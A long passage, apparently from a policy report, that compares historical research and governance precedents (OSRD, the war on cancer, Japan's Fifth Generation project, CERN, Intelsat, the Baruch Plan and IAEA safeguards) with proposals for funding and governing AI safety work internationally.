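Penicillin shows the value of backing two approaches. One group of firms tried to grow more of it from mould, while chemists, some of whom promised results within months, tried and failed to synthesise it. The mould growers raised monthly output from 425 million units in December 1943 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945. At about a million units per patient, that was enough to treat roughly 650,000 patients a month, up from 425. Pursuing synthesis also had a drawback, because some firms apparently hesitated to build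 fermentation plants that a synthetic drug might make worthless.

The malaria programme tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. Its best discovery, chloroquine, came too late for the war. Atabrine, a drug already on sale before the war, protected the troops instead. Soldiers had disliked it because of its side effects, but researchers established that it was safe and effective, and General MacArthur then more or less ordered his men to take it.

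OSRD therefore succeeded overall, but with some failures and lucky escapes. Gross and Sampat warn that people who ran it wrote much of its history, some of them while campaigning over postwar science policy. OSRD was also on the winning side, so choosing it as an example still introduces some selection bias.

### Patents in 1970

In a second study, *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Gross and Sampat measured how the wartime spending affected American invention over the following decades. They collected all the OSRD contracts from the archives and matched them to the full record of US patents. They compared "clusters", each consisting of one field of technology in one county, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the centre of radar research. They measured each cluster's exposure by the share of its 1940s patents that OSRD had funded, then compared patenting before and after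 the war.

Before the war, patenting had followed similar trends in clusters that would receive OSRD funding and those that would not. By 1970 the clusters most exposed to OSRD funding produced 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters with none. Neither later government funding in the same places nor patents by OSRD's own contractors explained the gap. Gross and Sampat think the wartime work attracted new firms and inventors, who then attracted others.

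The similar trends before 1940 are good evidence that OSRD's money mattered, but they don't prove it. OSRD deliberately chose the strongest institutions (MIT alone received 23 percent of its research spending), and those places might have gained most from the postwar electronics boom even without that money. Gross and Sampat found that American patenting pulled ahead of foreign patenting in the fields OSRD funded, which makes it less likely that those fields were simply about to grow everywhere. They are cautious about applying the result today, when research is far larger and more international, and they note that many later attempts to create technology hubs have disappointed.

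The finding that a burst of applied research can leave a region more inventive has a more basic limit for AI safety, because a safety programme could produce a thriving industry and thousands of patents without making any AI system safer.

Gross and Sampat base their advice for future emergencies mostly on how OSRD worked. They recommend choosing problems together with the people who will use the results, funding rival approaches when nobody knows which will work, and preparing for production early. They also favour a new agency, or at least a new kind of contract, because existing bodies change direction slowly. They argue that the United States did well on vaccines in the COVID-19 pandemic but would have benefited from one body overseeing research on treatments, testing and hospital practice too.

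### The war on cancer

In January 1971 President Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million to find a cure for cancer and called for the kind of effort that had split the atom and put men on the Moon. The National Cancer Act, which he signed that December, authorised roughly $1.5 billion over three years. It also let the director of the National Cancer Institute send his budget straight to the president. Some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976, the country's bicentenary.

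Researchers found no general cure for cancer, and the US death rate from the disease, adjusted for the population's age, kept rising until 1991. In 1986 the biostatistician John Bailar and his colleague Elaine Smith judged decades of work on better treatments a qualified failure and argued for more research on prevention.

A common explanation is that the programme tried to engineer a solution before scientists understood cancer. In 1971 they knew little about what turns a healthy cell into a cancerous one, whereas the bomb's designers already knew the main principles of fission. Yet as Mowery and colleagues describe, Congress pressed the programme's administrators to use more contracts that specified results and timetables, and fewer grants for open-ended research.

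But contracts alone can't explain the disappointment. Mowery and colleagues also point out that American military research on computers and semiconductors relied heavily on contracts for three decades, and it helped create whole industries. The difference is probably that the Defense Department could specify the performance it needed, test components against that standard, and buy the ones that met it.

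Wellerstein thinks the programme's reputation as a failure may be unfair, given how many cancers doctors can now treat and how much researchers learned. Later figures support this view. The cancer death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991 because of less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. Some of the cancer funding also supported research on tumour viruses that led scientists to the genes involved in human cancer. But the programme looked much worse after 15 years than after 50, so its later results offer little reassurance to people who need an answer within a few years.

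The underlying dispute continues at the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. As Foray and colleagues summarise it, members of Congress and patients' lobbies want money aimed at promising treatments, while many biomedical researchers reply that reliably finding a cure requires understanding the disease first. Politicians still like the original model. According to *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?* in Issues in Science and Technology, President Obama's initiative to end cancer echoed Nixon's in many respects.

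### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

Japan's Fifth Generation project was an attempt to build AI. In 1982 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry set up a research institute with the country's main computer makers and gave it ten years to develop a new kind of computer. People would talk to it in ordinary language, and it would make logical deductions from stored knowledge, using many processors at once. The government spent over ¥50 billion, about $400 million at the 1992 exchange rate.

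The institute built parallel computers and software for them, but hardly anyone found a commercial use for either. When the ten years ended, the ministry offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners.

Most commentators blame the project's early commitment to logic programming and to special hardware for running logic programs. In logic programming, a programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. Over the next decade, ordinary microprocessors improved so quickly that the special hardware lost much of its advantage over cheap general-purpose machines. Meanwhile, AI researchers increasingly turned to other methods.

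Kazuhiro Fuchi, who directed the project, said in 1992 that outsiders had exaggerated its aims from the start, which made the results look worse than they were. Its defenders treat it as basic research that advanced parallel computing and trained many Japanese engineers. That is a reasonable defence of the spending, but those achievements are much smaller than the aims that made the project famous.

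In 1983, long before Japan's programme had results to judge, Britain started its Alvey programme for advanced computing and the US Defense Department started its Strategic Computing Initiative, both partly in response to Japan. A programme can evidently become a model because of its ambition alone.

The Fifth Generation had a respected director, steady funding, a deadline and the cooperation of industry. Admirers of Apollo usually praise the same features, so these alone can't explain why Apollo succeeded.

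### The Moon and the ghetto

In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could land people on the Moon could not solve the problems of its poorest city districts. He thought that for some problems nobody knew what would work, and that a bigger budget would not automatically produce the knowledge. Many people blamed a lack of political will, and Nelson accepted that politics also mattered. *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (Nelson, 2011) contrasts medicine, where people have learned to prevent or cure many once-fatal diseases, with schooling, where they have made little progress in how they teach children.

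His article with Mowery and Martin makes a related argument about climate change. In the Manhattan Project and Apollo, the government agency that paid for the technology was also its only customer, so it knew what it wanted and did not have to persuade anyone else to use the result. Cleaner energy needs millions of buyers around the world, from power companies to dairy farmers, and most of them already own equipment that works. The first versions of a new technology are often expensive and unreliable, so research money alone would leave good inventions unused. Mowery and colleagues therefore want governments to support early users and to make polluters pay through a carbon tax or a cap on emissions.

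Gross and Sampat broadly agree about the Manhattan Project but think OSRD as a whole is a better model for problems of this sort. *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes OSRD as many moonshots at once. It served several armed services and allied governments, and it sent scientists into the field to help units use radar. Gross and Sampat acknowledge that the comparison is limited, because a general could order his troops to use a new device, while a government that wants cleaner energy depends largely on private companies and households to adopt it.

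### Two kinds of safety work

None of these scholars was writing about AI safety, so the rest of this argument is an inference from their work. It depends on separating two jobs that people often group together.

Some safety work consists of building a specified test or tool. A government institute might want a test of whether a model can break into a certain kind of computer network without help, or software that records everything an AI agent does. The institute can write down what the product must do, try it out and use it, so it is both sponsor and customer. OSRD's methods suit this work well. The institute could give short contracts to two or three rival teams, let them choose their methods, and extend the contracts of those that made progress. Prizes could work too, since this work can have the precise targets and easily verified results that Mowery and colleagues think prizes require.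 Short contracts would be especially useful because a test can become obsolete once a new model can recognise it.

The US military also often required a company that won a semiconductor contract to share its know-how with a second supplier. A safety institute could do the same, so that it never depended on a single firm for an important test.

Finding out what would make a very capable system safe is much more like the cancer problem of 1971. Nobody can yet write the specification, and the managers of a central programme would be tempted to choose one approach early, as those of the Fifth Generation did. This work suits long grants to many groups, preferably from several funders who disagree with one another. British medical research has been funded this way for decades by research councils, the health service, charities and drug companies. Mowery and colleagues attribute its success partly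 to the repeated failure to merge the public funders, which left each free to follow its own strategy.

The malaria programme could consider 14,000 compounds because it had tests that eliminated nearly all of them, and developing those tests was one of its early tasks. Alignment researchers still lack equivalent tests, so it would be sensible to centrally direct work on better ways to expose unsafe systems and leave the search for safe designs to many independent groups. These tests would probably not prove that a method works, but they could stop funders from supporting an ineffective one for years.

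A research agency has no power to make rival companies adopt a good method. Regulation or legal liability could make it expensive to ignore a safer method, as a carbon tax makes it expensive to keep burning fossil fuels. Companies should not have too much say in what researchers study. American agricultural researchers listened closely to farmers and got their results into use, but they favoured farmers' short-term needs and were slow to take up biotechnology. If AI companies steered safety research, it would probably help a good deal with their current models but less with the much more capable ones to come.

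The two jobs also differ in timing. James Conant, Bush's deputy, thought that the time for basic research was before a crisis, because during one there was only time to apply what people already knew. A government could wait for an emergency before setting up an OSRD to build tests and tools, although that would be unwise. If it also left the open-ended research until then, the new agency would have very little to apply.

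## Shared laboratories and joint enterprises: CERN and Intelsat

Open-ended research needs funding that lasts for decades. Twelve European governments agreed to provide it jointly for particle physics when they founded CERN, the laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Scientists have been calling for a "CERN for AI" for nearly ten years, and politicians have taken up the phrase, but people use it for quite different organisations. Intelsat, a less famous precedent, built the first worldwide network of communications satellites and, unlike CERN, sold a service.

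### How Europe got its laboratory

After 1945 many of Europe's best physicists moved to the United States, where the government paid for accelerators, machines that speed up particles and smash them into each other or into a target. No European country could afford to match the largest ones. In December 1949, at a conference in Lausanne, a French official read a proposal by the Nobel laureate Louis de Broglie for a laboratory shared among nations. The following June the American physicist Isidor Rabi persuaded UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and culture, to support regional laboratories. Eleven countries signed a provisional agreement in February 1952. Twelve agreed on a permanent convention in 1953, and it took effect in September 1954.

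In an informal history, Konrad Seifert gives most of the credit to Edoardo Amaldi, an Italian physicist who had turned down a post in Chicago because the secrecy of American research shocked him. Amaldi and Pierre Auger, UNESCO's head of science, travelled around Europe to win over governments and sceptical colleagues. Niels Bohr doubted that such a large project was feasible, and the British wondered whether the money would be better spent elsewhere.

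Seifert thinks the American government had its own reasons to help. A joint laboratory would bring West Germany back among its neighbours, and one without reactors would draw European physicists away from work on bombs. He calls his account a patchwork of inferences, so his claims about motives call for some caution, although the historian John Krige has made a similar case about Rabi. If they are right, CERN had a powerful sponsor that wanted it to succeed and did not need to control it.

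### The terms of the convention

CERN's convention limits it to fundamental research and bars work for military purposes. The laboratory must publish its results or make them generally available. Members pay in proportion to national income, and the original convention capped any one country's share at 25 percent.

Each member of CERN has one vote on the governing council, however much it contributes. Chatham House, a London think tank that has examined CERN as a model for AI, explains that each member sends two delegates, one for its government and one for its scientists, who share that vote. The council decides by simple majority.

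CERN's members put their money into one site and a few very large machines. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers spent a decade designing and building the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring. Physicists used it to find the Higgs boson in 2012. A physicist from a small country can use a machine that her own government could not have built, then take what she learns back to her university.

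Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead a confederation of European AI laboratories, think Europe should copy this arrangement closely. They credit CERN's success to its treaty, its independence from industry, its mix of scientific and political delegates, its long-term public funding, its single site, and the way researchers come and go. The confederation's members would benefit from such a laboratory, but the list is still a useful standard for judging organisations that call themselves a CERN.

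### Three kinds of "CERN for AI"

For a course on AI governance, Darryl Wright compared the proposals and found it unclear whether they were meant to make AI safer or more capable. He warned that the analogy could make people wrongly think they know how to set up such a body.

Some people want a centre that does safety research and leaves others to build frontier models. Chatham House says it might supply benchmarks for robustness, auditing tools, and data for finding harmful biases. Companies have little commercial reason to provide these for everyone. Ian Hogarth, AISI's first chair, has supported an international institution that studies AI safety without a profit motive.

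Others want Europe to compete with the American companies. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* argues that a European institute producing world-leading trustworthy models could win the EU a market share worth trillions of euros.

The most ambitious version is a single international project to build advanced AI. A forum post, *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear*, cites CERN as the precedent for such a project, called MAGIC. Governments would ban everyone else from training systems with more than a certain amount of compute, and MAGIC would release its discoveries only after showing that they were safe. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has described a milder form of collaboration. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked him whether he would advocate a pause if every other major company agreed to one. He said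 he thought he would, and that he had always dreamed of developers collaborating scientifically as AGI came close (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026).

### A blueprint with more ARPA than CERN in it

The most detailed plan is *Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The proposed institution would study how to make general-purpose AI trustworthy and aim eventually to work on the most advanced systems. At least a quarter of its compute and staff spending would go to foundational research, such as interpretability and designs with mathematical guarantees about what a system can do. It would spend the rest on training large models, applying them to problems like cyber defence, and developing hardware.

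The think tank estimates the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The EU, national governments and private partners would provide most of the money at the start. Later the institution could also earn money by licensing its models and renting out spare computers.

The blueprint bases its research management on ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA. ARPA has few scientists of its own. It hires programme directors for limited periods and gives each the freedom to fund outside teams working on one ambitious problem. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had recommended this model in his 2024 report on European competitiveness.

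A programme at the new institution would start with one person's idea, such as a way to detect deception inside a model. She would have three months to work out a strategy, a budget and measures of success, and defend them to the leadership and independent experts. If they approved, the leadership would assign the programme to one of two security tiers. Work with few security risks would usually go to universities and companies across Europe. Work that an attacker could misuse would nearly always go to an in-house team, often at a secure site.

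The programme would end after five to seven years. The institution would then publish the results, license them to companies or, for the most dangerous models, let customers use them only on its own computers. The think tank would accept a success rate of about one in ten, provided the successes were important enough.

A board of political representatives from the member countries would set the overall direction but stay out of daily management. Two independent panels would advise it, one on whether the work still served the mission and the other on training and releasing models. Companies could advise but not vote. The founding members would be the EU, its close neighbours in the European Economic Area, and partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive work, while partial members would pay less and have less access.

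The think tank also rejects CERN's legal form because it thinks a treaty organisation would take too long to set up. It prefers a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body that can combine public and private money. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, is a Joint Undertaking and was operating ten months after the proposal, whereas CERN took more than four years. However, EuroHPC has struggled to recruit, and auditors found that it had just 36 staff in 2023.

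The proposed institution would hardly be a CERN by Hoos and Irgens's standard. It would have no treaty, take private money, put only politicians on its board and spread much of its research around Europe. The think tank has sensible reasons for each choice, mostly to do with speed and the sensitivity of the work. But these choices mean that CERN's record offers little support for the proposal, and the think tank concedes that the British and German versions of ARPA are too new to judge.

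Cost is a further difficulty. CERN's members could together afford a machine as good as any in the world, but even €35 billion over three years is, per year, less than 2 percent of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend in 2026. The blueprint responds that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had done well with relatively little. A few months later the same think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, noted in its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy* that even DeepSeek had needed infrastructure worth billions.

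### From von der Leyen's proposal to RAISE

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, adopted the idea in July 2024 in *Europe's Choice* (2024), her political guidelines for a second term. She proposed a European AI research council to pool resources similarly to CERN, as summarised in Lewis Silkin's *Ursula von der Leyen sets priorities for new EU presidential term* (2024).

By the Paris AI summit of February 2025, von der Leyen was applying the CERN comparison to data centres. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), she said she wanted to repeat CERN's success in "AI Gigafactories", where researchers and companies would share very large computers. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) announced a €20 billion fund for four of these sites, each with around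 100,000 advanced chips. The Commission also repeated the promise of a research council.

Bidding for the gigafactories did not open until 30 July 2026, when the plan had grown to seven sites. *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* (Telecompaper) reports that the EU hoped for over €10 billion of public money, including matching funds from member states, and another €20 billion from private investors. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion of this was committed, and the chips will still be American.

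The research council became RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) called it a virtual institute envisioned as a "CERN for AI". The European Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* (2025) reported that its pilot began in November 2025 with €107 million. This is about a third of 1 percent of the sum in the blueprint.

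RAISE has one branch for using AI in science and another for research on AI itself. Under the call for the second branch, the European Commission's *Apply AI*, existing institutes would form a network, agree on a five-year research agenda and supervise doctoral students together. The Centre for Future Generations had urged the Commission to give RAISE a central site with its own research teams and a large share of the gigafactories' computers, in addition to a network like the one in the call.

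In October 2026 the Commission added a donation scheme. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Nvidia, Google DeepMind and the French AI company Mistral among the first to pledge resources, which can include computing time, models and training. The Commission also opened three online platforms and will review the pledges every year.

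Little of this concerns the safety of frontier AI. RAISE has a working group on trustworthy AI, but RAISE's *Open Science & Trustworthy AI* describes the group as dealing mostly with openness, integrity and reproducibility in scientific research. CERN is now part of the effort. In October 2026, CERN and Mistral announced plans for a model that would learn from billions of simulated particle collisions. The model should help physicists but has nothing to do with controlling advanced AI.

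Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of "playing with words", and they are right about the organisation. A network of institutes may still be good value for €107 million, but it cannot show whether a real CERN for AI would succeed, because the EU has not tried to build one.

### Brundage's single project

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, proposes a project far larger than RAISE, in which a growing coalition of companies and countries would develop the most advanced AI together for civilian use. His moral argument is that everyone is exposed to the risks, so no single company or government should decide how to run them.

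He also makes two practical arguments. First, the best security engineer and the best safety researcher each work for only one developer today, and it may not be the one with the most capable system. Second, a joint project well ahead of everyone else could slow down if it found a safety problem, whereas companies with similarly capable systems are afraid to.

Under the proposal, the coalition would first develop secure chips and data centres so that nobody could steal the model weights. It would then work on safety, with companies trying to break one another's models and outside scientists studying systems they can't examine now. Members would agree on tests to pass before each increase in capability, and on how much risk to accept. Only then would they combine their computers and research secrets to build AI well beyond human ability, which they would afterwards distribute, mostly in weaker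 versions.

Brundage expects capabilities to advance faster once members pool their resources, because no company controls most of the relevant compute and each knows tricks that the others don't. Members could also switch computers from automated safety research to automated capabilities research. He considers this the most dangerous step, though he thinks even a fairly reckless joint project might be safer than the present competition.

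That judgement depends on the coalition having a real lead. If a major company or China stayed outside and kept up, the members would have made AI more capable without gaining any time. They would feel the same pressure to cut corners as before, but with a larger system. Brundage suggests dividing up the research secrets so that one defector could not take them all, but he worries that this might make it harder for outsiders to trust the project.

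He also admits that he doesn't know what to do about military AI, and at one point wonders whether the project should include defensive military work after all. He accepts that the project could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy. He would have many governments and the public share in its decisions to keep a single organisation from concentrating power, perhaps with some members of the public chosen by lot.

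He is not sure he wants to keep the name. He slightly prefers it to "Manhattan Project for AI", which suggests a crash programme, but he notes that both names can mean many things and that the International Space Station and Intelsat are also possible comparisons. His doubts seem well founded, because CERN publishes its results, while his project would have to guard its model weights and perhaps hide some of its methods from its own staff.

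### What physicists could afford to share

CERN's rules worked partly because its members gave up little by following them. By the 1950s, the results of high-energy particle physics had little commercial or military value, so France lost little when a Swedish physicist read them. Governments kept secret work on bombs and reactors in national laboratories. In AI, the valuable work and the scientifically interesting work are largely the same, so a company that shared how it trains its best model would be giving its main product to rivals.

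An accelerator is also easy to share safely. Thousands of visitors can use the Large Hadron Collider, but none of them can remove it, and a country that left CERN would lose access to it. Model weights lack this protection because they can be copied. Chatham House points out that researchers who design tests may need to be able to copy a model, which could harm the company that made it and spread the model before anyone had tested it properly.

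This problem is worst for a joint project to build AI and smallest for a centre that does only safety research. Most safety methods can be published, for the reason given in the discussion of Bletchley Park, and Chatham House thinks interpretability research may not need the latest models. But CERN was indispensable to physicists because it owned the best machines, and a safety centre would lack that advantage. It would have to ask companies for access to their models, much as AISI does, and would probably learn of dangers later than the companies' own staff. Some researchers might prefer to stay at the companies that have the newest systems.

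The centre would be better protected than a national institute from pressure by any one government. CERN has this protection because it is a treaty organisation funded by many governments. When the White House asked companies in September 2026 to withhold models from AISI, Britain had little means of objecting. An international centre with the United States among its members might have been harder to shut out, although the American government would first have had to agree to join.

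### Intelsat, with votes for customers

In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Rose Hadshar argue that Intelsat is a better precedent for a joint AGI project than a physics laboratory or a weapons programme. They argue that people will use AGI mainly for commercial purposes, and Intelsat built a technology that was both commercially and strategically important.

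Intelsat began in August 1964. The United States was the only Western country able to launch communications satellites, and Congress had already created a private company, Comsat, to run the American part of the business. President Johnson's government invited other countries to become part-owners, though it could have left Comsat to build a purely American system. Each country's share of the votes matched its share of the cost, which was based at first on forecasts of its international telephone traffic.

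Comsat started with 61 percent of the votes, enough to block any decision. For major decisions, it also needed the support of partners holding at least another 12.5 percent. Britain could not provide this alone with its 8.4 percent, but Britain and France together held 14.5 percent. Comsat also managed the system for all the partners. The first satellite, Early Bird, was launched in April 1965, and by July 1969 the network covered enough of the world to broadcast the Moon landing live.

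The other owners disliked that Comsat dominated Intelsat and that American firms won most of the contracts. Under permanent agreements that took effect in 1973, each member's share followed its actual use of the satellites, and no member could cast more than 40 percent of the votes on the governing board. American control declined as other countries used the system more. Membership eventually passed 100 countries, and the owners turned Intelsat into a private company in 2001.

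MacAskill and Hadshar base their case on this history. The United States got a worldwide system sooner and with more goodwill than it could have alone, and its allies gained a stake in a technology they could not yet build. For AI, the same bargain would let the leading country keep control at first while giving others a reason not to start rival projects. It is more realistic than CERN's rule of one vote per country, which an American government with a large lead would be very unlikely to accept.

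The comparison with Intelsat also has weaknesses. A satellite telephone call needed a ground station at each end, so Comsat could not sell calls to France without French cooperation. An American AI company can serve French customers over the internet, so France has less to bargain with. The Netherlands and Taiwan have more bargaining power, because the leading chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. An Intelsat for AI would probably have to start with countries like these.

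Intelsat also did not have to share the military part of its technology, since the Pentagon launched a separate satellite system. The Soviet Union, America's main rival, stayed out and founded its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. In the 1970s the United States agreed to launch a Franco-German satellite only if its owners did not use it to compete commercially with Intelsat, which helped persuade Europeans to build their own rocket, Ariane. A partner that is kept dependent may use its stake in a joint enterprise while it works on an alternative.

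A bigger problem for safety is that Intelsat existed to expand satellite communications as fast as it could. Its owners argued about contracts and prices but never had to decide whether the next satellite was too dangerous to launch. Votes weighted by use would suit commercial disputes better than decisions about safety. The heaviest users of AI would have the most votes and often the most to lose from a delay, while countries that hardly used it would have almost no say over a risk they shared. An AI project could copy Intelsat's ownership structure and still give the power to stop a training run to a separate safety board whose votes were not weighted by use.

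### Laboratory or limits

Some people who want binding limits on AI regard all these projects as a distraction. A European laboratory that politicians could agree on would probably start late, build models behind the frontier, and do little to restrain the companies ahead of it. A merger of the leading developers might restrain them, but the companies and governments involved show no sign of agreeing to one. These critics think political will and enforcement are lacking, not research. They argue that governments should first agree on what nobody may build, then set up inspectors to check, along the lines of the IAEA. A popular plan for a laboratory could let governments appear to act while they delay that agreement.

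The usual reply is that regulators can set good limits only if they know which abilities are dangerous, how to measure them before release, and what a developer could do to make a system safe enough to allow. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that AI companies put about 2 percent of their research budgets into safety, compared with 50 to 90 percent in some other industries. Frazier's *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* criticises American legislators for concentrating on rules that support innovation and neglecting investment in research on AI's risks.

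AISI and several charities fund this research, so it is an exaggeration to say that nobody does. But the sums are small, and no international body funds it on anything like CERN's scale. The reply is therefore a fair argument for more money but a much weaker one for a giant laboratory. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes a $12-million-a-year institute of about fourteen scholars to work out basic concepts for governing AI, as the RAND Corporation did for nuclear strategy. The blueprint's annual budget would pay for about a thousand such institutes. Technical work on large models costs far more than scholarship, but much of it would not need a new frontier model.

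A laboratory and limits are also less opposed than either side suggests. MAGIC's supporters want both, though they admit they have yet to win over the countries and companies that matter. A smaller shared laboratory could work on the tools a treaty would need. The blueprint's hardware programme includes tamper-resistant features that would help verify how people use AI chips, and Brundage wants joint research on chips that can report their location. He says no government or company has made such features a major priority. Inspectors would need them, or something like them, to check a data centre without seeing everything its owner does there.

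## Nuclear control and inspection: the Baruch Plan and the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has decades of experience inspecting sensitive plants without learning all their owners' secrets, and people who want an international body to police AI usually start from its example. The IAEA was the second attempt at international nuclear control. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which a far stronger body would have owned the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. MAGIC's supporters similarly want one international project to control the most advanced AI. Negotiations over the Baruch Plan had failed by the end of 1946.

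### A plan to own the uranium

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating over its control. Roosevelt mainly wondered whether Bohr was a security risk. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how the idea nonetheless became official American policy within two years.

The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946, and the US government needed a plan to present to it. Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led a committee whose consultants, among them Oppenheimer, worked out the details. Their report, finished in March, assumed that inspection alone would not work and proposed that a UN body called the Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium and run every mine,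 refinery and plant that could contribute to a bomb. Countries could still operate power stations, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured" so that nobody could make a weapon from it. This is not possible, though scientists then believed it was. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would be left with most of them if the arrangement collapsed.

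Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, and Baruch altered it first. In his version, private companies would keep the mining and refining. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States went on making bombs. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005).

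Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. All countries would destroy their atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, each would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto.

### Why the negotiations failed

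Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the plan's failure had more than enough causes. One was the order of the steps. Because only the United States had the bomb, any plan carried out in stages would leave one side exposed until the last stage was complete. Under Baruch's version, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium and laboratories at the start, and the United States would hand over its bombs at the end, if it had not withdrawn by then. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

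Inspection raised a similar difficulty, because checks thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have revealed the locations of Soviet plants to American bomber crews. Soviet leaders had some reason to worry, since several American generals favoured a preventive war and even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher known for his pacifism, wanted the United States to threaten one.

Neither government wanted an agreement enough to run such risks. In August 1945 Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. American officials valued the bomb as a counterweight to the larger Soviet army, and many expected to keep their monopoly for years. Groves wrote in 1948 that comparing Soviet industry with American industry was like comparing an oxcart with an automobile, but the Soviet Union tested its first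 bomb the following year.

The diplomacy was also poor. Truman had picked Baruch largely because Congress liked him, and Baruch changed the plan partly because he refused to be a mere "messenger boy". He then spent much of his effort trying to abolish the veto, although with or without a veto, the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty was the threat of war. The scientists who might have criticised the plan were busy lobbying over a domestic atomic energy law. Still, Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have succeeded. They think success would have required a very different world, such as one in which Stalin had died in 1945, or in which the United States and the Soviet Union both had the bomb and similar armies.

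They still find some encouragement in the story. A scheme that would have sounded absurd in 1940 became the policy of the world's strongest country, and hard-headed politicians as well as idealists supported it, though much of that support was shallow. They advise people who want such agreements to work out what each side would lose by cooperating, since governments often don't say. They cover the Soviet side in less detail than the American side because historians have written much less about it.

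The problem of who goes first would probably recur with AI. If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of new systems, beginning with a survey of each other's data centres, the country that was behind would reveal how far behind it was and where its chips were, while the leader kept the models it had already trained. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, blames the failure of 1946 on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. That explanation is true but incomplete, because even a government willing to give up some sovereignty would want to know what it would be left with if the other side pulled out halfway.

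### Smaller steps, from 1953 to 1997

The UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an international agency in a speech called "Atoms for Peace", and the IAEA opened in 1957. The agency was meant to help countries use nuclear energy and to check that they did not use that help for military purposes. Röhrlich writes that Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable despite its risks, draw public attention away from the bomb and shape the new international order.

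The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, gave the agency most of its present work. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and in return could have civilian nuclear technology. The five that had tested weapons by 1967 kept them and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Each country without weapons must accept safeguards, the accounting, monitoring and inspection the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards are voluntary for the five, as the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* explains.

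For two decades inspectors concentrated on the material and sites that countries had declared. In 1991 they uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, which had signed the NPT. The agency's board confirmed in 1995 that inspectors should check whether a declaration was complete as well as correct, according to a timeline by the US Department of Energy (2021). Under a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol of 1997, countries tell the agency about more of their nuclear industry, including research and uranium mines, and let inspectors visit more places at short notice. By about 2020 it was in force for 136 parties, including some that were not IAEA member states.

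*The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a commentary by Signore Galilei, compares this history with the debate over superintelligent AI and suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than one powerful monopoly. The dates fit that reading, but the partial route was slow. The IAEA opened 11 years after Baruch's speech and gained the right to look widely for undeclared work 40 years after that.

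### How inspectors follow plutonium

Safeguards work roughly like a bank audit, with some physical security added:

1. **Declaration.** A country tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has, how much, where it is and what it is for, as the IAEA's *Safeguards Basics* sets out.
2. **Accounting.** Each plant records everything that comes in, goes out or changes form. Inspectors also examine the plant's design, so that they know where material could leave.
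3. **Seals and cameras.** Between visits, tamper-proof seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what happens around it.
4. **Inspection.** Inspectors count fuel rods and cans of powder, measure some of them, and compare the results with the records. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, describes this accounting as the agency's basic method, with seals and cameras as a supplement.
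5. **Report to the board.** If something doesn't add up and the country can't explain it, the agency's staff report to its Board of Governors, on which 35 countries sit.
6. **Referral.** The board can report a country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. The IAEA can do neither.

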